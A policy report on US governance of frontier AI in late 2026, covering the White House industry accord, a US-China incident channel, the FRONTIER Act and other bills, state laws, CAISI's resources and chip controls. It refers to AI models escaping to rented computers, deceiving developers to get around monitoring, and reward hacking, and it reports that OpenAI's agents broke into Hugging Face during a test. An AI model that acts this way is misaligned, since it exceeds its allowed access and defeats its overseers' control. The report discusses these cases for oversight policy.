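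The meeting also dealt with a more immediate worry. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secure. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". It is useful for a task force to share such assessments, because banks and the public need to hear from someone with access to the evidence. The assessment would be more convincing if people outside the companies and the government could examine that evidence too.

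### The case for the accord, and its critics

The best argument for the accord is its speed. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while a federal regulation usually takes more than a year and Congress has been unable to agree on a law. Because the technology is changing quickly, an audit in early 2027 may prevent more harm than a stricter one in 2029.

A second argument is that the main competitors signed together. This partly answers Anthropic's worry about acting alone, since six companies have promised the same four layers. Zuckerberg called this "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and said it should give people more confidence in the technology, though he has an interest in people believing so. The accord also leaves out stopping, the most expensive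 measure. Auditors cost an AI company very little compared with a delayed release, and Anthropic feared being alone in delaying.

Defenders of voluntary agreements can also argue that they make later laws easier to write and pass. By the time Congress acts, the companies will have auditors with some experience of frontier models, and legislators will be able to see which checks found real problems. The signatories have already conceded in writing that a law may make sense, so they would be embarrassed to oppose a bill that required only what they say they already do. But companies may refuse to accept anything stricter than the accord. A law that copied its four layers would make the audits compulsory but still wouldn't let officials stop a release.

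Democrats have criticized the task force more than the audits. Representative Lori Trahan, who is preparing her own bill on independent testing, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authorization from Congress. Hindustan Times reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations.

Gottheimer's doubt may be settled soon. If the companies name credible auditors by the end of December and the task force recommends compulsory notification in February, it will be hard to dismiss the effort as public relations. If the auditors are consultants with no access to the models, he will have been right. Trahan's objection is harder to meet, because even an excellent task force can't give itself legal powers or bind the president who takes office in January 2029, and Trump can dissolve it at any time.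 The companies' promises might outlast his presidency, since they made them "regardless of whether this is required", but Anthropic rewrote its safety policy within three years when circumstances changed, and any of the six companies could likewise revise its commitments under the accord.

The critics are right about authority and survival, but some things have changed since June, when developers could submit a model for review or ignore the government. The companies now have tasks with deadlines, and Clayton has taken responsibility for following up on them.

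### A warning channel with Beijing

An American model could also escape to computers in China, or a Chinese model to computers in the United States, and each government would have little authority on the other's territory. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi then endorsed the results at their summit in Washington.

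The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the results in similar terms but wrote "SI" instead of "AI", and claimed the leaders had agreed to use that wording. The Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". The difference in wording probably has no practical effect, since Trump uses both names for the same technology.

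The governments disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said a few days after the summit that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He presented the dialogue with Washington as one channel among several. A direct channel suits Trump because it requires no rules. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

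According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said in a speech on November 10 that in the next round he expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. American officials would therefore discuss pre-release tests with China while such tests remained voluntary in the United States.

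Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency reported, more vaguely, that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A shared rule on military AI would be important, but this one rests on Bessent's summary, and "major" is open to wide interpretation.

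It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. UDN gave the date as November 27, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the promised exchange, but it lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farm exports, so it can't have left much time for comparing methods of testing models. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

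The channel has no publicly known trigger or owner. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Secret arrangements may exist, as militaries often keep such details private. A channel that belongs to trade negotiations could also suffer when trade relations worsen. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

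Even a basic channel could prevent a disaster. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, while the other country's government could not show that it hadn't ordered an attack. If an American company's agents did this in China by accident, a quick call from Washington might stop Chinese officials from retaliating, provided they believed it. They would have more reason to believe it if the two sides had already exchanged technical evidence in a drill or a minor case. But Washington can't make the call unless it knows about the accident, and American developers have no general federal duty to report one.

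## Bills in Congress and laws in the states

A proposal is easier to judge once it is a bill, because a bill needs definitions, deadlines and penalties. A bill also leaves a record of who supported it and how far it got. In late 2026 Congress had several detailed bills on frontier models, but none had become law.

The most comprehensive bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. It began as part of a much larger draft.

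### From a 269-page draft to a bill

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years. In return, it would have barred states for those three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though not how people use them.

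Software trade groups liked the draft. Unions and consumer groups attacked it, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the limit on state laws.

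The draft also covered so many subjects, from school lessons to fraud, that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan broke it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July containing most of the package, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

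### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the rules by doing part of the training later. Duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous three years.

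| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and send regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
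| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates that about five companies would fall into the top group. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Parshall (2026) welcomes the fact that the basic duties apply regardless of revenue. Under the June draft, a well-funded lab with nothing to sell yet could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government.

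He is less happy that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The sponsors expect that as computing becomes cheaper, companies that pose little danger will be able to afford 10^26 operations. But as with Biden's threshold, more efficient training could let a dangerous model fall below it, and officials could not then include that model.

The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, which could be easy if the framework is weak. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, whereas an auditor under the White House accord reports only to the company's board. A verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected.

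The bill defines "good enough" in a strange way. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model helping with weapons or evading human control. A model that promised great advances in medicine could therefore pass despite a considerable risk of disaster, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The bill leaves verifiers to propose methods and the Commerce Department to approve them.

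The bill is clearer about when developers must report incidents. They would have to report stolen model weights (the trained parameters), any loss of control, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. They would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the danger has grown. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. Parshall thinks the term covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, but the bill does not define it, and he wants the sponsors to clarify this.

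### Turning a model off

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release, or use inside the company if the Secretary decided that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an emergency, a provisional order could take effect at once, before the developer had a chance to respond, and would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed.

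Developers could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the government would have to justify the order with evidence. Courts could review a final order but mostly could not suspend a provisional one. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would provide the power to act that Trump's order of June 2026 lacked. The harder case is a model that has already copied itself to rented computers. Its developer would have to report the escape within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened. If someone's life was in immediate danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop using its own copies and any models derived from them.

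The escaped copies would be harder to stop with an emergency order, which binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. A cloud company that has unknowingly rented computers to the model is none of these, so the bill gives the Secretary no clear power to make the company switch those computers off, though it would probably cooperate if asked. Section 8 is therefore better suited to a developer that refuses to stop than to a model that nobody can control.

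Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. One argument for this is that an administration without a proper procedure will improvise. In its comments on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticized a government response that relied on powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. An exclusive procedure would protect companies from such a response. It would also make any such restriction depend on one department, and Parshall notes that the bill does not explain how Commerce should work with the FBI or CISA during an attack.

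### An office without a budget

On paper, the bill makes clear who would be responsible for carrying it out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports, so large developers would know whom to contact. The Secretary of Commerce would have the final say on emergency orders.

The FRONTIER Act would give that official few resources. It appropriates nothing, and developers would pay only enough in fees to cover the cost of registration. The June draft would have funded CAISI and made it a permanent office by law, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and Parshall points out that the appointment has no fixed term.

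Reports could also contain very little detail. The bill requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether the model was in internal use, and leaves any other details to later regulations. Parshall's strongest objection is that nobody would have a general power to investigate. He compares this with aviation, where one office collects confidential reports of near misses and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. The Under Secretary could check on the very largest companies by ordering an extra assessment or asking to see a verifier's unredacted report. Officials would mostly have to accept what smaller developers told them.

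Escalation would be uneven too. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would need a verifier. In other cases the Under Secretary would have to review a report but would not have to pass it on, and the Secretary would never be required to act.

These faults are easier to repair than they may look. Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another, and it could add subpoena power in an extra section. The bill already has most of the structure of a plan because it specifies what triggers action, who is responsible and what legal powers they have. A later president could not repeal it alone, though one who opposed it could appoint an Under Secretary who did very little.

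### Trahan's rewrite

The dispute over state laws continued after the draft became a bill. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue companies that broke the disclosure and audit rules.

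This ban is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Parshall warns that a court could strike down the federal disclosure rules, perhaps for violating companies' freedom of speech, but leave the ban on state rules standing, so that neither federal nor state rules would protect the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objected to the limit on states and to the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections.

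Trahan changed course after the election and, on November 19, published a summary of a new version of the bill with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By late November, Trahan had not published the text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

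He might refuse because many supporters thought new duties on developers were worth accepting in exchange for a single national rule. Under a federal floor, companies would take on the new federal duties and still have to follow stricter rules in any state that wanted them. The change may also worry some of Trahan's fellow Democrats. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, had praised the original bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the original clause was a serious obstacle for Democrats, who will soon decide which bills get a floor vote.

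### Three rival bills

Josh Hawley introduced his testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Before releasing a model, developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over what the department asked for. The bill sets no passing grade, so it is less strict than an approval system, which is how it is usually described. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a passing grade.

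Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would therefore have a definite end, which most campaign versions of the idea lacked. But this is an odd condition for ending it, because creating an agency would not show that the models had become any safer.

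According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secure systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Companies can at least test for these abilities before release. But AI already speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into other companies' systems in July. The ban might cover models that people use now if one or two criteria were enough, and it might come too late if a system had to meet all of them.

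Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a more limited measure, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, but it was still in committee in late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

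He and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with three under the FRONTIER Act.

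The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. One would let Homeland Security order a shutdown, while the other would reserve orders against imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. Section 8 overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to it. A developer that received an order from Homeland Security could therefore argue in court that it came from the wrong department. Congress could fix this by adding one clause.

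### What Congress has passed, and what it has refused

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This is the clearest vote so far. Supporters of the moratorium then tried and failed to put preemption in the annual defense act for 2026. Senators of both parties were plainly unwilling to block state laws while offering nothing in exchange. We can't infer much from the vote about which federal rules they would accept, because it created none.

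The 2026 defense act included a modest attempt to plan for AGI. It required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI and work out how the military should adopt, oversee and if necessary override such systems. But its report is not due until January 31, 2027, and deals with the armed forces, so it will not settle who responds when a private developer loses control of a model.

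The parties are much closer on electricity, but even there, passing legislation has been difficult. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill directing state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill received 57 votes in the Senate, three fewer than it needed, because Democrats opposed it. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin work on a broader energy bill.

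Chip controls had the best prospects at the end of the year. Lawmakers were trying to attach several bills to the defense act for 2027. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using those chips remotely. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues connect the momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

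The defense act is useful because Congress passes one every year, and a president who vetoes it risks looking weak on defense. Stronger chip controls would partly answer the complaint that Washington has no plan, but they would not address dangerous models built in America.

### The votes in 2027

The new House will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, a count that leaves out three seats. The Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, counting independents with the party they join. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate.

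If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators:

House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

Even if Democrats won all three missing House seats, they would still need 28 House Republicans. All of this assumes that no Democrat defects, which is unlikely because some want independent testing and others want a halt. The Senate is harder, because a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against Trump. Three Republicans, including Obernolte, signed on to the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced, but Obernolte has not accepted the new version.

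An override is possible. Trump vetoed a defense act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. But that bill also paid the troops, and he had three weeks left in office. A standalone AI bill in 2027 would have neither advantage. Democrats would do better to attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill, or to propose something Trump would sign. Representative Sam Liccardo of California told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. The accord Trump signed in September also includes audits, so he might not see a law requiring them as much of a defeat.

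Democrats also have to decide who in Congress will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Semafor reported that by late November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a committee to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the December 1 election for Democratic leader to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

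The incoming leaders have an obvious interest in protecting their territory, but they also have practical arguments. Existing committees have staff who know energy, banking and defense, and a special House committee often can investigate but can't send bills to the floor. The other side can point to the June draft, which nobody could take through eight committees as a single bill. The FRONTIER Act is now in one committee and the AI Kill Switch Act in another, which makes conflicts like the one between their shutdown powers more likely.

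The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of more than two dozen House members, also plans to help with emergencies. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members would use their contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies to find out why and inform Congress. This could produce good information quickly if the companies are willing to talk. But a caucus has no subpoena power, so it would be in much the same position as the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act.

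### What the states already require

While Congress has argued about overriding state laws, the states have supplied most of the binding rules on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-safety law, SB 315, which its legislature passed shortly before the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists that vote among the events of an unusually busy few weeks. The table also includes SB 813, a California bill from 2025, in the form its author first introduced.

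| Measure | Main duty | Who receives reports | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
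| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | None; developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the attorney general approves | The attorney general and the legislature, from the certifying bodies | Loss of certification, which would have helped a developer defend itself in court | None |

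The federal bill borrows heavily from these measures. Its safety framework closely follows SB 53, its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its licensed verifiers resemble the private bodies in SB 813. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, described the June draft as turning leading state laws on disclosure, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. The model for auditing was probably Illinois, since neither California nor New York requires an annual outside audit.

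The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's SB 53 on one important point. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if it causes death or injury. A model could copy itself to rented computers and run there for weeks, and its developer would not have to report it unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. The federal bill drops the requirement that someone be hurt. Replacing state laws with the federal bill would therefore not weaken every rule. Trahan's floor would keep whichever rule was stronger.

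The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes and runs a warning center day and night, so it is well placed to pass on an alarm. SB 53 lets it share the reports it receives with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The law does not let the office enter a company's premises, test a model or order anyone to switch it off. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, but a developer that reports promptly has complied with this part of the law, even if its model is dangerous.

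New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services makes sense because its staff are used to supervising large companies with complicated internal controls. Its new office will assess developers and publish annual reports. But a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the state laws count a company as large, so a developer could treat it as a minor expense. If the developer's rented computers are in Virginia or Ireland, New York officials can do little except contact someone who has authority there.

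More states may pass AI laws. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. State laws passed in 2027 could give officials earlier warning of an escape, and a large state can influence how developers behave everywhere. But a state that received a warning would probably pass it to the federal government, where the FBI could investigate a crime and CAISI could offer technical help, though no statute requires either agency to take charge of an escaped model.

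## Staff, money and legal powers

CAISI, the federal office most likely to recognize an escaped AI model, runs on about $15 million a year. Budgets, job listings, audits and statutes help show whether the government could carry out a plan if it adopted one. They reveal little about classified work, and a headcount doesn't show how good the employees are.

### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

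Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) makes the budget ratio about eight to one. The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Associated Press seems to count only the yearly appropriation:

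Transformer: almost 6 × $15 million = almost $90 million

Associated Press: 8 × $10 million = $80 million

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. IFP sorted the tasks into four groups, compared staffing with organizations such as the British institute, and assumed each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The four groups of tasks would cost $52 million. Support staff, outside contracts and computing would raise the total to as much as $84 million. A minimal version of CAISI, which would run basic tests and skip many other tasks, would cost $26 million.

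The $84 million figure may be high, because IFP consulted people at AI evaluation organizations, who are unlikely to think evaluation needs less money. But even the minimal version costs far more than CAISI has. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for about 43 people at $350,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

Almost everyone involved says CAISI should have more resources. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. It prepared that request before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be much better at hacking than earlier models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year, and Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that figure.

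Their agreement has produced very little money. Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would authorize $20 million a year, and he withdrew an amendment to raise this to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year.

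### The people who work there

CAISI had three heads in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also been acting director of CAISI.

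CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, describes six teams, covering subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents. None of the six was hiring. The page also says the Action Plan gave the center 17 tasks, which NIST considers as important as ever. A shortage of money seems a more likely reason for the lack of hiring than a full staff, because the center has had departures.

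The staff may be much better than the budget suggests. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (trying to make models do what people intend). A few excellent researchers can find a flaw that a large, mediocre office would miss. But they can't handle several emergencies at once, and as Kratsios told the committee, people with these skills could easily earn more at private companies.

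CAISI's budget also leaves out what the intelligence agencies spend. The NSA has its own specialists and a classified budget, so the government as a whole can probably test AI models' hacking abilities much better than CAISI can alone. There is less reason to assume that an equally good hidden team tests for loss of control, because Trump's June order made the NSA responsible only for hacking.

### Tests that companies can decline

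CAISI has access to unreleased models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

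But developers take part voluntarily, and Transformer points out that neither the government nor the companies have to act on the results. The center's mission is also fairly narrow. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he directed it towards national security and foreign competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gives hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control isn't among the examples, though one team studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

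Outsiders now find it harder to judge CAISI's work. In June, after press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials to let the center publish where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he noted that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped American businesses avoid them. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

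That is slightly too strong. CAISI posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the press reports, and NIST has since announced a CAISI guide to preparing for incidents during model training and testing. The order may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have relaxed it.

CAISI looks less productive than the British institute in the published record. Developers release a document called a system card with each major model. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none from CAISI. However, CAISI could have reported its findings privately or in a classified setting.

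Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the center more attention and money. Reporting directly to the White House would save time in an emergency, but it would also make it harder for the public to trust a reassuring assessment.

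### What counts as a finished task

Biden's AI order shows how misleading a count of completed tasks can be. In July 2024, his White House announced that agencies had finished every action due in the order's first 270 days. In September, GAO reported that agencies had fully carried out the 13 management and hiring requirements it examined. This is an excellent record by federal standards, but an agency could complete many of these tasks by publishing guidance, appointing an official or sending a report to the White House. Trump revoked the order four months after GAO's report.

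In September 2025, GAO counted 94 federal requirements on AI that applied across the government. This inventory does not show how far agencies have carried them out.

The Action Plan is harder to audit because, as IFP notes, it contains only recommendations. An agency can ignore a recommendation that has no deadline without being late or breaking any rule. The 17 tasks given to CAISI have at least led to visible work, including the tests of Chinese models and the guide to incidents. An auditor could mark the guide as finished as soon as it was published, but it will help in a crisis only if developers have read it and practised what it recommends.

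Some of Trump's allies also think the government lacks capacity. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that Washington has for years "lacked the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to anticipate developments in AI. It recommends that Congress give CAISI more money and some influence over other agencies, and protect its mission from changes of administration.

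### Chip controls

Export controls on advanced chips are the government's most developed tool for AI. They rest on a statute, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, issues licences and investigates violations. A company must apply for a licence before selling a controlled chip to a Chinese customer. The bureau can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to sell to it.

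The controls are powerful, but the president can loosen them as easily as tighten them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

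This weakens Buchanan's claim that chip controls made sense under almost any forecast. He may have been right about the policy, but his successors had the same forecasts and did the opposite. The chip rules easily pass the tests for owner and legal authority but do badly on survival.

Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer that is accused of helping get restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating it. The New York Times reported that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, almost four weeks after the newspaper reported that American intelligence considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset.

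A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and it is normal for prosecutors to take over a serious case. The allegations remain unproven. Still, the bureau had the legal power throughout to list Megaspeed. It may have lacked evidence, staff or political support, but the public record doesn't show which.

Under the controls, Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power in data centers outside China. Commerce issued an interim rule on this practice on November 16, but the bureau still depends heavily on companies to find out who is really using data centers abroad. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

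### An export ban on an American model

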